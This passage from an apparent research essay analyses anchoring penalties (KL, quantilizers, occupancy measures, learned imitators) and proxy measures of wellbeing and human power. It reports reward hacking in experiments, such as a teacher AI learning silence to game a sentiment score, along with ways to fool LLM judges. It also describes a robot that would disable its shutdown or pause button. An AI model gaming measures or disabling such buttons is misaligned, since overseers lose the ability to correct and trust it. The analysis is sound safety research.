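Suppose an event has probability p under the base policy, and the AI wants to make it certain. The smallest change that does so is to behave like the base policy in the cases where the event happens, and to drop all other cases. Each remaining case becomes 1/p times as likely, so the divergence is

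KL = ln(1/p)

Making a one-in-a-million event certain produces a divergence of about 13.8 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. With a penalty weight of λ, the AI will make the event certain if doing so raises the score by more than 13.8λ. Over a conversation of 256 tokens (the word fragments that language models produce), the divergence averages only about 0.05 nats per token.

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 never has a KL divergence above ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. But limiting the KL divergence to 4.6 nats doesn't protect as well as the quantilizer does, because KL divergence is an average over everything the AI might do. Under that limit, the AI could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to about 38%, whereas the quantilizer could raise it to at most 0.01%.

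Total variation distance is even worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that if a designer limits the total variation distance from the base policy, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the AI's flawed objective. This is true even if the base policy perfectly copies a trustworthy person.

KL penalties are weakest against heavy-tailed errors in the score. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that when the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true value, loosening the KL penalty raises true value without limit, provided that true value itself has a light tail and no upper limit. It proves similar results for a quantilizer, an AI that picks at random among options above some score. As that threshold rises, true value grows without limit if the errors have light enough tails and falls back to the human average if they have heavy ones.

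*Catastrophic Goodhart* also reports tests of two open reward models, which score a chatbot's replies during training. The larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 replies from another language model, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve. A search for texts that Starling greatly overrated found little to exploit. Using the best of them 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.026, with a divergence of about 13.35 nats.

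These results are reassuring about the chatbots of 2024, but light-tailed rewards only suggest that the errors are light-tailed. The errors are also probably related to true value, and the favourable theorems apply only when they are not. A few months later, El-Mhamdi and Hoang likewise concluded that the tail of the errors is critical.

Capping the reward for each action prevents the heavy-tail problem, as does capping each life's score, but capping only the average makes things worse. Once the average is near its cap, the AI can gain little by raising it further and does better by reducing its divergence. It can keep the average high with very little divergence by copying the base policy almost always and very rarely exploiting one huge error, which leaves true value about where it started.

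### Similar actions in different situations

Both the quantilizer and the KL penalty compare what the AI does with what a person would do in the same situation. They don't necessarily account for how often the AI causes those situations.

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions and copies a person exactly in all but the first. In the first, it always chooses an irreversible option that a person would choose one time in 1,000. The divergence for that decision is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. The average over all 1,000 decisions is only about 0.0069 nats, even though the AI makes the other 999 in situations that a person would have had a one-in-1,000 chance of reaching.

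The occupancy measure records where a policy spends its time. For a situation s and an action a, Laidlaw and colleagues define it as

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × the expected sum of γᵗ over all times t at which the system is in s and takes a

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later moments count for less. In the example, the divergence between the two occupancy measures would be close to 6.9 nats, about a thousand times the average divergence in actions.

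Their theorem, which guarantees a gain in true reward as long as the proxy gain is large enough relative to the chi-squared divergence, uses occupancy measures. They also prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can provide such a guarantee. They then compared the two kinds of penalty in five settings. Apart from the traffic and diabetes simulators, these were:

- a simulated pandemic, in which the AI sets the level of lockdown and the proxy leaves out the political cost of some decisions
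- a chatbot, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one in the place of the true reward
- a small grid world, in which a robot waters tomatoes but also earns proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using chi-squared penalties at the best strength tried. Higher numbers are better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

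| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| Proxy, penalty on visited situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

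The chatbot has only one penalised result because each conversation amounts to a single choice, which makes the two kinds of penalty the same. In every setting, optimising the proxy without a penalty produced worse results than the base policy, and either kind of penalty prevented nearly all of that loss.

The two penalties differ most in the glucose task. With a penalty on actions, the AI's best result was slightly worse than the base policy, because small reductions in insulin added up to dangerous glucose levels. With a penalty on visited situations and actions, it closed about 86% of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward. In the pandemic task, even the best version of the penalty closed only about a fifth of that gap, so a penalty can stop exploitation and still miss most of the possible improvement.

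The penalty on situations could keep glucose near its usual range because the simulator's description of a situation already included the patient's glucose level, the quantity that mattered for health, so the penalty could compare it directly. To protect friendship in the same way, a designer would need a description of situations that included friendship. The penalty on situations therefore still requires a list of features, which the penalty on actions avoided, although the penalty on actions failed in this case.

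A designer might avoid choosing features by describing situations with raw recordings, such as video and sound, and training a classifier to compare them. As with whole populations, the penalty would then protect only what the recordings contain and the classifier can detect. The designer might instead add up the divergence in actions over the AI's whole life rather than averaging it. A limit on the total also limits the divergence of anything that follows from those actions, including the situations visited. But if the total is small enough to rule out rare disasters, it allows almost no divergence per decision when spread over a million decisions, and the AI can use it all on one of them.

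### A test of whether any penalty strength works

Even a penalty on visited situations needs a λ that permits real improvements and blocks exploitation. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested how often such a λ exists. They trained three agents in each of four small grid worlds. The first learned in a version of the world without any loophole, and its behaviour served as the reference. The second learned from a flawed reward and exploited the loophole. The third learned from the true reward. The researchers then checked whether any λ ranked the third agent above both others.

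Let J be an agent's flawed reward and D its divergence from the reference, with the subscripts F for the reference agent, H for the exploiting one and O for the one trained on the true reward. If exploitation is further from the reference than real improvement, a suitable λ has to satisfy

(J_H − J_O) / (D_H − D_O) < λ < (J_O − J_F) / D_O

For the earlier made-up examples of the modest improvement and the overrated world, this gives a workable range for λ of about 1.35 to 2.5. If exploitation scores higher than improvement and is no further from the reference, no λ works.

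Opryshko and colleagues ran ten repetitions with two divergences and two ways of turning what an agent had learned into behaviour. With the first way, the agent chose actions with probabilities that rose smoothly with their estimated value. With the second, it took the action that seemed best 95% of the time and a random action the other 5%. The table shows the share of repetitions in which some λ worked.

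| Grid world | Smooth, √χ² | Smooth, KL | Mostly best action, √χ² | Mostly best action, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | 0% | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Absent Supervisor | 100% | 100% | 40% | 50% |
| Tomato Watering | 0% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Rocks and Diamonds | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In Rocks and Diamonds, the agent should collect diamonds and avoid rocks, but a switch makes the flawed reward give ten points for each rock. The diamond collector did not rank above both alternatives at any penalty strength in any repetition.

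The test is narrower than the table suggests, because it only ranks three finished agents. Training a new agent under the penalty might have found a good compromise. Laidlaw and colleagues did this in their own tomato world, with a different base policy, and got excellent results. Opryshko and colleagues also propose a competing method, in which an agent predicts how learning from each new experience would change its behaviour and discards the experience if the change looks bad by its current estimates. This did nearly as well as training on the true reward in all the worlds they tried. However, the method needs initial data free of exploitation. In the grid worlds, that data came from a copy of the world with the loophole removed, and nobody has such a copy of human society.

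An anchoring penalty still works best when improvements are near the reference and exploitation is far from it. But the most valuable improvements to human life, such as an end to infectious disease, may be a long way from anything people have lived through.

### When the base policy is a learned imitation

So far, the base policy has been human behaviour itself. In practice, a designer has only a finite record of that behaviour and must train a model to imitate it. Cohen and colleagues argue that using such a model as the base policy can undo the protection.

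An AI can be close to a model of people and still be infinitely far from the people themselves. Suppose a trusted person would never take a certain action, but an imitator that has seen only some of the person's life gives it a probability of one in 1,000. The divergence from the person to the imitator is about 0.001, so the imitator is excellent by the usual standard. An AI that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but its divergence from the person is infinite because it sometimes takes the action that the person never would.

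Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that could explain how people behave. The imitator gives shorter programs more weight and lowers the weight of programs that predict badly.

1. Take any explanation of human behaviour that fits the record so far.
2. Build a second explanation, under which people behave in exactly the same way until some unprecedented event happens, and from then on do whatever earns a nearly maximal score.
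3. Since the event hasn't happened yet, the record fits both explanations equally well.
4. The second program is longer than the first by at most a certain number of bits, so the imitator must give it at least a fixed fraction of the first one's weight.
5. Once the event happens, an AI can adopt the score-maximising behaviour at a limited divergence, because the imitator already considers that behaviour possible.

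The extra length is

Δ = K(objective) + K(event) + K(target) + d

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies something, the target is a number needed to search for a policy with the desired score, and d is a small constant. The total divergence is at most about Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats. If Δ were 100, that would be 69 nats. This sounds like a lot next to the 13.8 for a one-in-a-million event, but it arises only once. Over a million later decisions, it averages less than 0.0001 nats each.

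The event can be harmless. It only has to be new and easy to describe, such as the first day on which the world's population exceeds nine billion. More data helps very little. As the record grows, the simplest events that haven't happened yet become more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this increase is slower than any computable function that grows without limit. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

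The theorem concerns an ideal imitator that no real system can run, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. It also proves only that the penalty allows some policy with nearly maximal reward, and training might not find that policy. Cohen and colleagues think that if the ideal imitator fails, we should also worry about very careful learners, because better systems may come to resemble it.

They looked for a mild version of the effect in a real language model. An AI played a teacher in a written conversation, while Mixtral, an open language model, played the student. The AI earned reward when another model rated the student's replies as positive in tone. Its base policy was Mixtral's prediction of what a teacher would write, and the AI could diverge from that policy by at most 10 or 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens.

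The AI allowed 20 nats of divergence learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, so mutual silence reliably earned reward. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences. After that, Mixtral also assigned high probability to further silence, so continuing it added almost no divergence. The AI also changed the line spacing to fit more empty replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, the AI did the same less consistently. In longer conversations with the same total limit, the share of empty replies stayed about the same or rose.

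A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to an event that happens about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a real teacher would repeatedly say nothing to a student who writes things like "I didn't want to bother you" even that often. The AI was therefore probably much further from real teachers than from the model of them. When another language model compared pairs of transcripts, it chose the unmodified Mixtral teacher over the 20-nat AI about 89% of the time and over the 10-nat AI about 85%.

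The experiment had only seven training runs, and the researchers discarded one because that AI had learned to earn much less reward. The outcome was bad teaching rather than a catastrophe, and the experiment doesn't test the theorem's claim that the highest-scoring behaviour is usually simple. But it does show the central step of the proof, in which an AI uses a small permitted divergence to switch to simple, inhuman behaviour and then stays there.

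### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a different base policy, from earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. This policy imitates a person by giving each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation of human behaviour assigns to it, rather than an average. If three plausible explanations give an action probabilities of 20%, 10% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%, whereas an equally weighted average would give it 10%. If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, the imitator never overestimates how likely a person is to take an action. An AI's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so limiting the first also limits the second.

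The probabilities that the cautious imitator assigns to actions usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the AI takes no action and asks a person what to do. A theorem shows that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time. The probability of asking must therefore shrink towards zero, but the requests needn't stop. If the probability at decision t were 1/√t, for instance, the sum would be finite, yet the AI would still ask about 2,000 times in its first million decisions.

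Cohen and colleagues describe several drawbacks of the imitator. It is impossible to compute exactly, and nobody knows how to approximate it well enough. They are reluctant to substitute a handful of trained models where mistakes could be catastrophic. If the explanations disagree about everything, the imitator may leave no action available. An AI that avoids everything a person might never do will also avoid some of the best things a superhuman system could do.

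An AI that rearranges societies would also get the least useful help when help mattered most, because it would be asking in situations unlike any in the record, and the people answering would have no experience of them either. They could still refuse, which is a real protection. But if a change's effects on friendship will take twenty years to appear, even a trusted person's sincere answer about whether to go ahead may be little better than a guess.

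### Human actions and unfamiliar lives

Suppose a designer solves all these problems and builds an AI that is never more than a hundred times as likely as a real person to take any given action. People's lives could still end up very far from the reference lives.

Suppose human advisers recommend cutting off a difficult friend in one conversation out of a hundred, and this advice reliably improves a person's reported mood over the following week. An AI adviser that selects the top 1% of human advice by that score could give it every time. A human adviser might well say the same thing in any one of those conversations. But human advisers differ from one another, whereas the same AI would favour the same advice across a billion conversations. A society could lose a large share of its friendships this way, even though no single action was unusual.

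The designer could treat the billion conversations as one choice. Human advisers would practically never all give the same advice, so the bound would then prevent the loss of friendships. As with long plans, though, it would also prevent nearly all of the improvement in each conversation.

No person has ever been in the AI's position. If the base policy describes one person at a desk, an AI that can hold a million conversations at once is far outside it. If the base policy is meant to describe what a person with a million assistants would do, there is no record to learn from, and the imitator has to extrapolate to the kind of new situation where Cohen and colleagues expect it to be least reliable.

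Human behaviour also includes a good deal of wrongdoing. Some husbands control their wives' money, as Renate's does, so an AI that managed household money as people generally do would sometimes help one partner control the other. A designer can reduce this by having the AI imitate only people with good judgment. But somebody then has to decide whose judgment is good, which brings back some of the disagreement about values that anchoring was meant to avoid.

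Even admirable people changed how everyone lives by building railways, factories and television networks, mostly through ordinary decisions about work and money. The gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen the same way. A manager who replaces one clerk with software is acting normally, and an AI manager that did the same would stay close to the base policy with each replacement.

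In defence of anchoring to human behaviour, people would have made many of these changes anyway, and we don't usually want to forbid change. An AI no more dangerous than the people it imitates would be a great achievement, and limiting its behaviour is probably the best available protection against sudden disasters that people almost never cause. But slow changes made up of ordinary actions may show up only in how people's lives turn out. To detect them, a designer still has to compare lives, and so needs features that reflect what people are losing.

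## Adding measures of meaning, relationships and agency

A distance measure can include more than incomes, routines and moods. A designer could ask people whether their lives have meaning, record whom they confide in, calculate how much they are able to do, or have judges read their life stories. Each of these adds something that ordinary records leave out. An optimizer could satisfy each measure even if the meaning, relationships or agency behind it were missing, though some measures are much harder to fake than others.

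### Asking people about meaning and flourishing

VanderWeele and colleagues measured flourishing with the Secure Flourish Index, which averages a person's answers, each from 0 to 10. A designer could penalise an AI whenever the scores in its world fall below those of the reference lives.

The survey is cheap to run, and *A brief measure of complete subjective well-being in Germany* mentions plans to include it in the American Nurses' Health Study, which has 275,000 respondents. This weakens the premise that the features we can measure in practice cover little beyond routines and incomes.

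Psychologists usually report a questionnaire's reliability as Cronbach's alpha:

α = (k / (k − 1)) × (1 − Σσᵢ² / σ²)

Here k is the number of questions, σᵢ² is the variance of the answers to question i, and σ² is the variance of people's total scores. Alpha is near 1 when people who score high on one question also score high on the others, and it is 0 when the answers are unrelated.

| Questionnaire | Sample statement | Alpha |
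|---|---|---|
| Secure Flourish Index | "I understand my purpose in life." | 0.81 and 0.89 in two Chinese samples |
| Meaning in Life Questionnaire, five statements on having meaning | "My life has a clear sense of purpose." | 0.82 to 0.86 among American students |

The Chinese figures come from *Higher exposure to childhood adversity associates with lower adult flourishing*, and the American ones from Schutte, Wissing and colleagues (2016), in *Rasch analysis of the Meaning in Life Questionnaire*. Scores are also fairly stable over time. *Physical education and sports teacher candidates' perspectives on meaning in life* reports correlations of about 0.9 between answers given four weeks apart. Even single questions do reasonably well, with a reliability of about 0.72 for life satisfaction, according to *Would the Real Loneliness Please Stand Up?*

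These are good numbers, but they measure consistency. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too low is perfectly reliable.

The questionnaires also have limitations. Schutte and colleagues found that the statements on having meaning distinguish poorly between people with a lot of it, and most of their 601 respondents were in that range. Someone with an exceptionally meaningful life could therefore lose a good deal of that meaning and still tick "absolutely true". In *Validating the Korean versions of the flourish index*, Ha, Weziak-Bialowolska and colleagues (2026) tested the flourishing questions on 1,217 Korean adults and found signs that people gave flattering answers to the questions about character. One of these questions asks people to rate whether they "always act to promote good in all circumstances".

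Those people had nothing to gain from their answers. *What If Applicants Fake Their Responses?* reports that when test-takers do, as job applicants do, faking raises scores considerably and bunches them at the top of the scale. Under an anchoring penalty, the AI would have a strong incentive to influence everyone's answers. It could coach people, or lower their idea of what a good relationship is. The index asks whether people are content with their relationships, and someone whose only confidant is a chatbot might honestly answer 9.

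### Recording who confides in whom

A designer could instead ask people to name the people they confide in. The answers form a network that shows how many confidants each person has, how often two people name each other, and whether someone's confidants know one another. The nurse's closest friend would then appear in a record. With the network, we could also distinguish the village with one large ring of friends from the village with 33 closed groups.

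The General Social Survey has asked Americans who they discuss important matters with. In a 2006 paper, *Social Isolation in America*, McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Brashears reported that the share naming nobody had risen from about 10% in 1985 to about 25% in 2004. Other sociologists later argued that much of the rise was an artefact, because each name led to further questions and an interviewer could finish sooner by recording none. If tired interviewers can distort this measure unintentionally, an optimizer targeting it could do so far more effectively.

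Mutual naming is harder to fake, because two people have to give matching answers independently. But an AI could still pair people off, schedule weekly talks about important matters and write both sides of the conversation. A complete list of who trusts whom would also be useful to any secret police, so collecting it could reduce people's freedom.

### Calculating people's power

Neither questionnaires nor networks record what people could have done instead. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose calculating it and making it the AI's objective. They measure a person's power in bits:

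W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

The sum runs over every goal g that the person might have, so the AI does not have to infer which ones they actually have. V(g) is the probability that they would reach g if they wanted to, given what they know, how well they plan and how others behave. The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, so reliable options count for more than gambles.

If ζ = 2 and the two possible goals are staying in a marriage and leaving it, Karin's power is log₂(1² + 1²) = 1 bit, because she would get whichever she wanted. Renate could stay but not leave, so her power is log₂(1² + 0²) = 0 bits, and the two women are no longer at distance zero. If a friend's help gave Renate an even chance of leaving, her power would rise to log₂(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.32 bits.

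Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small simulated grid with one robot and one human. A locked door blocked the human's way, and the robot was rewarded only for increasing the human's power to reach any open square. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and then moved out of the way. This shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour without any guess about what the human wants. The test was very easy, though, because there was nobody else whose power the robot could reduce.

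They also analysed other simple situations, with less reassuring results. Such a robot might give people false beliefs about each other if true beliefs would make them worse at reaching their goals. It would usually disable a button that would destroy it, because its help counts towards people's power. If it rated its help highly enough, it might disable the pause button too.

Power in this sense can also consist of trivial choices. In a later version of the theory, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) requires that power depend only on how reachable the goals are, regardless of what they are. Suppose an AI takes away Karin's freedom to leave her marriage and offers her eight breakfast cereals instead of one. She loses 1 bit and gains 3, so her measured power rises by 2 bits. A designer could weight the goals, and Heitzig and Potham suggest using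 a model of what people want. That would help, but the AI would then need the kind of knowledge about people's goals that the original formula did without.

The formula for a whole population gives limited protection to people with little power. Each person contributes −2^(−ξW), where ξ (xi) sets how much inequality counts. At ξ = 1, the value in the 2025 experiment, taking someone's only bit of power can't be justified by any gain to one other person who already has a bit, but it can be justified by gains to two such people. Protecting one person against gains to a million others would require a ξ of about 20.

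### Judges who read whole life stories

All these measures start from a fixed list of questions or goals. A judge who reads a person's life story can notice things that nobody thought to list, such as the neighbour who got Lola ready for school. The designer would show judges pairs of stories and ask which life is better, or which is more like a life they recognise. From many such choices, a standard formula gives each life a number:

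probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

where a and b are the numbers for the two lives. The penalty would grow as the AI's lives fell below the reference lives on this scale.

People can't read millions of stories, so language models would have to do most of the judging. The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing* suggests a similar direction for research, in which models interview people and assess aspects of wellbeing that are hard to quantify. It also cautions that a measurement of wellbeing shouldn't be mistaken for wellbeing itself.

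There is more evidence on how models judge chatbot replies. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about which of two ordinary replies was better more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues found that a fixed reply that ignored the question had a win rate of 86.5% on a popular test judged by a model. Zhao, Liu and colleagues reported in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) that a model could mark an answer correct when it contained only a colon or an opening such as "Thought process:".

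Developers can train judges to resist known tricks, and newer judges may well be better. But an anchoring penalty depends on how well a judge handles the strangest cases an optimizer can find, and the judge's agreement with people on ordinary cases is weak evidence of that. A life story is also harder to check than a chatbot's reply. If Renate's husband wrote her life story, a careful human judge might find nothing wrong with it. An AI that picked lives for their stories would favour lives that read well, such as those with hardships overcome and a reconciliation near the end.

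### Whether every new measure becomes another proxy

As a critic could object, the designer has only lengthened the list of surface proxies. How much this matters depends on how the gap between what is measured and what is valued changes.

The gap can shrink. In the earlier example with income, health, friendship and freedom, it shrank when the penalty covered friendship as well as health.

Adding questions doesn't always add protection. Ha and colleagues found the two questions about relationships partly redundant, so someone who faked an answer to one could probably fake the other without extra effort. Similarly, if people's answers to ten questions all change when their expectations fall, the ten questions give little more protection than one.

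Adding a measure can also move the loss to something the penalty still doesn't cover. Suppose the AI's only goal in the same example is to raise income from 5 to 6. If the penalty covers health and friendship, the AI can take the resources from freedom, which falls from 5 to 3.74. If it covers health and freedom, friendship falls by the same amount, and total value is the same in both cases. The loss would tend to move towards whatever is hardest to measure, and agency is a likely candidate.

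In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), Yang, Cakmak and colleagues report all three outcomes. They trained assistants in small grids to increase one user's empowerment, defined as how much information the user's actions carry about what happens next. A bystander shared the grid but wasn't part of the objective. The bystander ended up with less empowerment than with a randomly acting assistant in 27% to 56% of the layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. One assistant stopped on the square the bystander was trying to reach. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner, because freeing them wouldn't have increased the user's empowerment.

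Yang and colleagues then added the bystander's empowerment to the objective. Across 106 layouts where the original assistant had done harm, this increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached significantly fewer goals.

Facebook tried something like this on real people in 2018, when it began ranking posts partly by whether they would lead to "meaningful interactions", which it learned to predict from surveys of thousands of users. Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics* describes this as a proxy for wellbeing, and criticises the lack of any public evaluation of whether wellbeing improved. In 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported that Facebook's researchers had warned in internal memos that the change was rewarding outrage. Angry arguments produce a lot of comments, and the ranking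 system could do little to distinguish them from warm conversations.

Heitzig and Potham write that their measure will "almost certainly miss some subtle but potentially important aspects" of power, so they want the AI to maximise the measure only softly, choosing better actions more often than worse ones but not always choosing the best.

### What would make the gaps tolerable

A measure doesn't have to be perfect. It is enough if faking it takes more effort than supplying the real thing.

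In the example with four attributes, suppose the penalty holds health, freedom and people's answers about friendship at their old levels. Real friendship at that level uses 25 of the 100 units of resources. If the AI can fake the answers with 4 units, it lets friendship fall to 0 and puts the other 21 units into income, and total value drops from 20 to 16.78. If faking takes 30 units, it uses more resources than real friendship does, so the AI keeps friendship at its old level.

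This favours measures that are hard to fake, even if they are hard to collect. To find out whether people could leave their marriages or jobs, an independent body could offer a random sample of them money and a place to live, and see who leaves. Renate might be among them. Such tests would be slow and intrusive, but coaching people to give the right answers wouldn't be enough to pass them. The condition also gets harder to meet as the AI improves.

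Hiding the measures also makes faking harder. Suppose auditors have 100 separate tests and draw five at random after the AI has acted. An AI that has faked half of the tests passes all five about 3% of the time. If it has faked 90, it passes 58% of the time, so the tests need to differ enough that no single trick works on most of them. Hidden tests can't be part of the objective the AI uses to plan, so they can detect a bad world only once it has begun to exist. People would also have good reason to distrust a secret list, though publishing each test after its use would partly address that.

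Partnership on AI argues that measures need continual revision, because people learn to game them and circumstances change, and that those affected should have a say in choosing them. The post admits that nobody knows how to ask a billion users what to optimise for. Like the proxy updates that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analysed, revision depends on somebody noticing what is going wrong. People may not object if the AI has slowly changed what they expect from a friendship, and their objections may have little effect if it has disabled the pause button to protect them.

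It also helps to leave some measures out of the objective. Jenkins and Nericcio (2023), in *Evaluating Metrics for Impact Quantification*, draw on Sen and Nussbaum to propose a scorecard that people would use to compare AI applications by their effects on human capabilities. An AI that never optimises the scorecard has less reason to game it. But an expert interviewed for the paper pointed out that reliable numbers of this kind could easily be added to the function a system optimises, and a developer who trusts the numbers will be tempted to add them.

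### What each added feature blocks

Every feature that protects people from a bad change can also hinder a good one. If a worthwhile change has a 10% chance of lowering any given feature, independently of the others, it has a 35% chance of lowering none of ten features and about a 1.5% chance of lowering none of forty. With forty features, a strict rule that none may get worse would therefore forbid nearly all such changes. A penalty can still allow them, but it grows with each feature lowered.

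The spread of women's paid work illustrates what adding such measures might have done. About 34% of American women were in the labour force in 1950, and about 60% were by 2000. The KL divergence of the 2000 split from the 1950 one is about 0.14, roughly seven times the figure for the earlier rise in city residents. Over the same period, people married later, had smaller families and put more children in day care. A designer in 1950 who wanted to protect relationships might well have added all three to the distance, and each would have made the penalty larger.

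A designer could try to avoid this by penalising only losses. Heitzig and Potham mention using their measure as a constraint, so that total human power must not fall, though they warn that the constraint may be impossible to satisfy. Women's paid work would probably have satisfied it. Suppose a husband has 3 bits of power and his wife has 1. If they move to 2 bits each, the husband loses power, but the total under Heitzig and Potham's formula rises from about 0.68 to 1, because the formula gives extra weight to whoever has less.

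A floor under reported happiness might have blocked the same change. In *The Paradox of Declining Female Happiness* (2009), Stevenson and Wolfers found that American women had reported less happiness since the 1970s, both in absolute terms and relative to men. They didn't show that paid work was the cause, and women may have come to expect more from life. Whatever the cause, an AI penalized for every drop in the average would have had a reason to slow the change.

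Letting people revise the list wouldn't necessarily have helped either, at least early on. In Gallup polls in the late 1930s, about four in five Americans disapproved of a married woman taking a paid job if her husband could support her. Opinion shifted over the following decades, as more people had a wife, mother or colleague who worked. A strong enough penalty would have kept most of them from having that experience.
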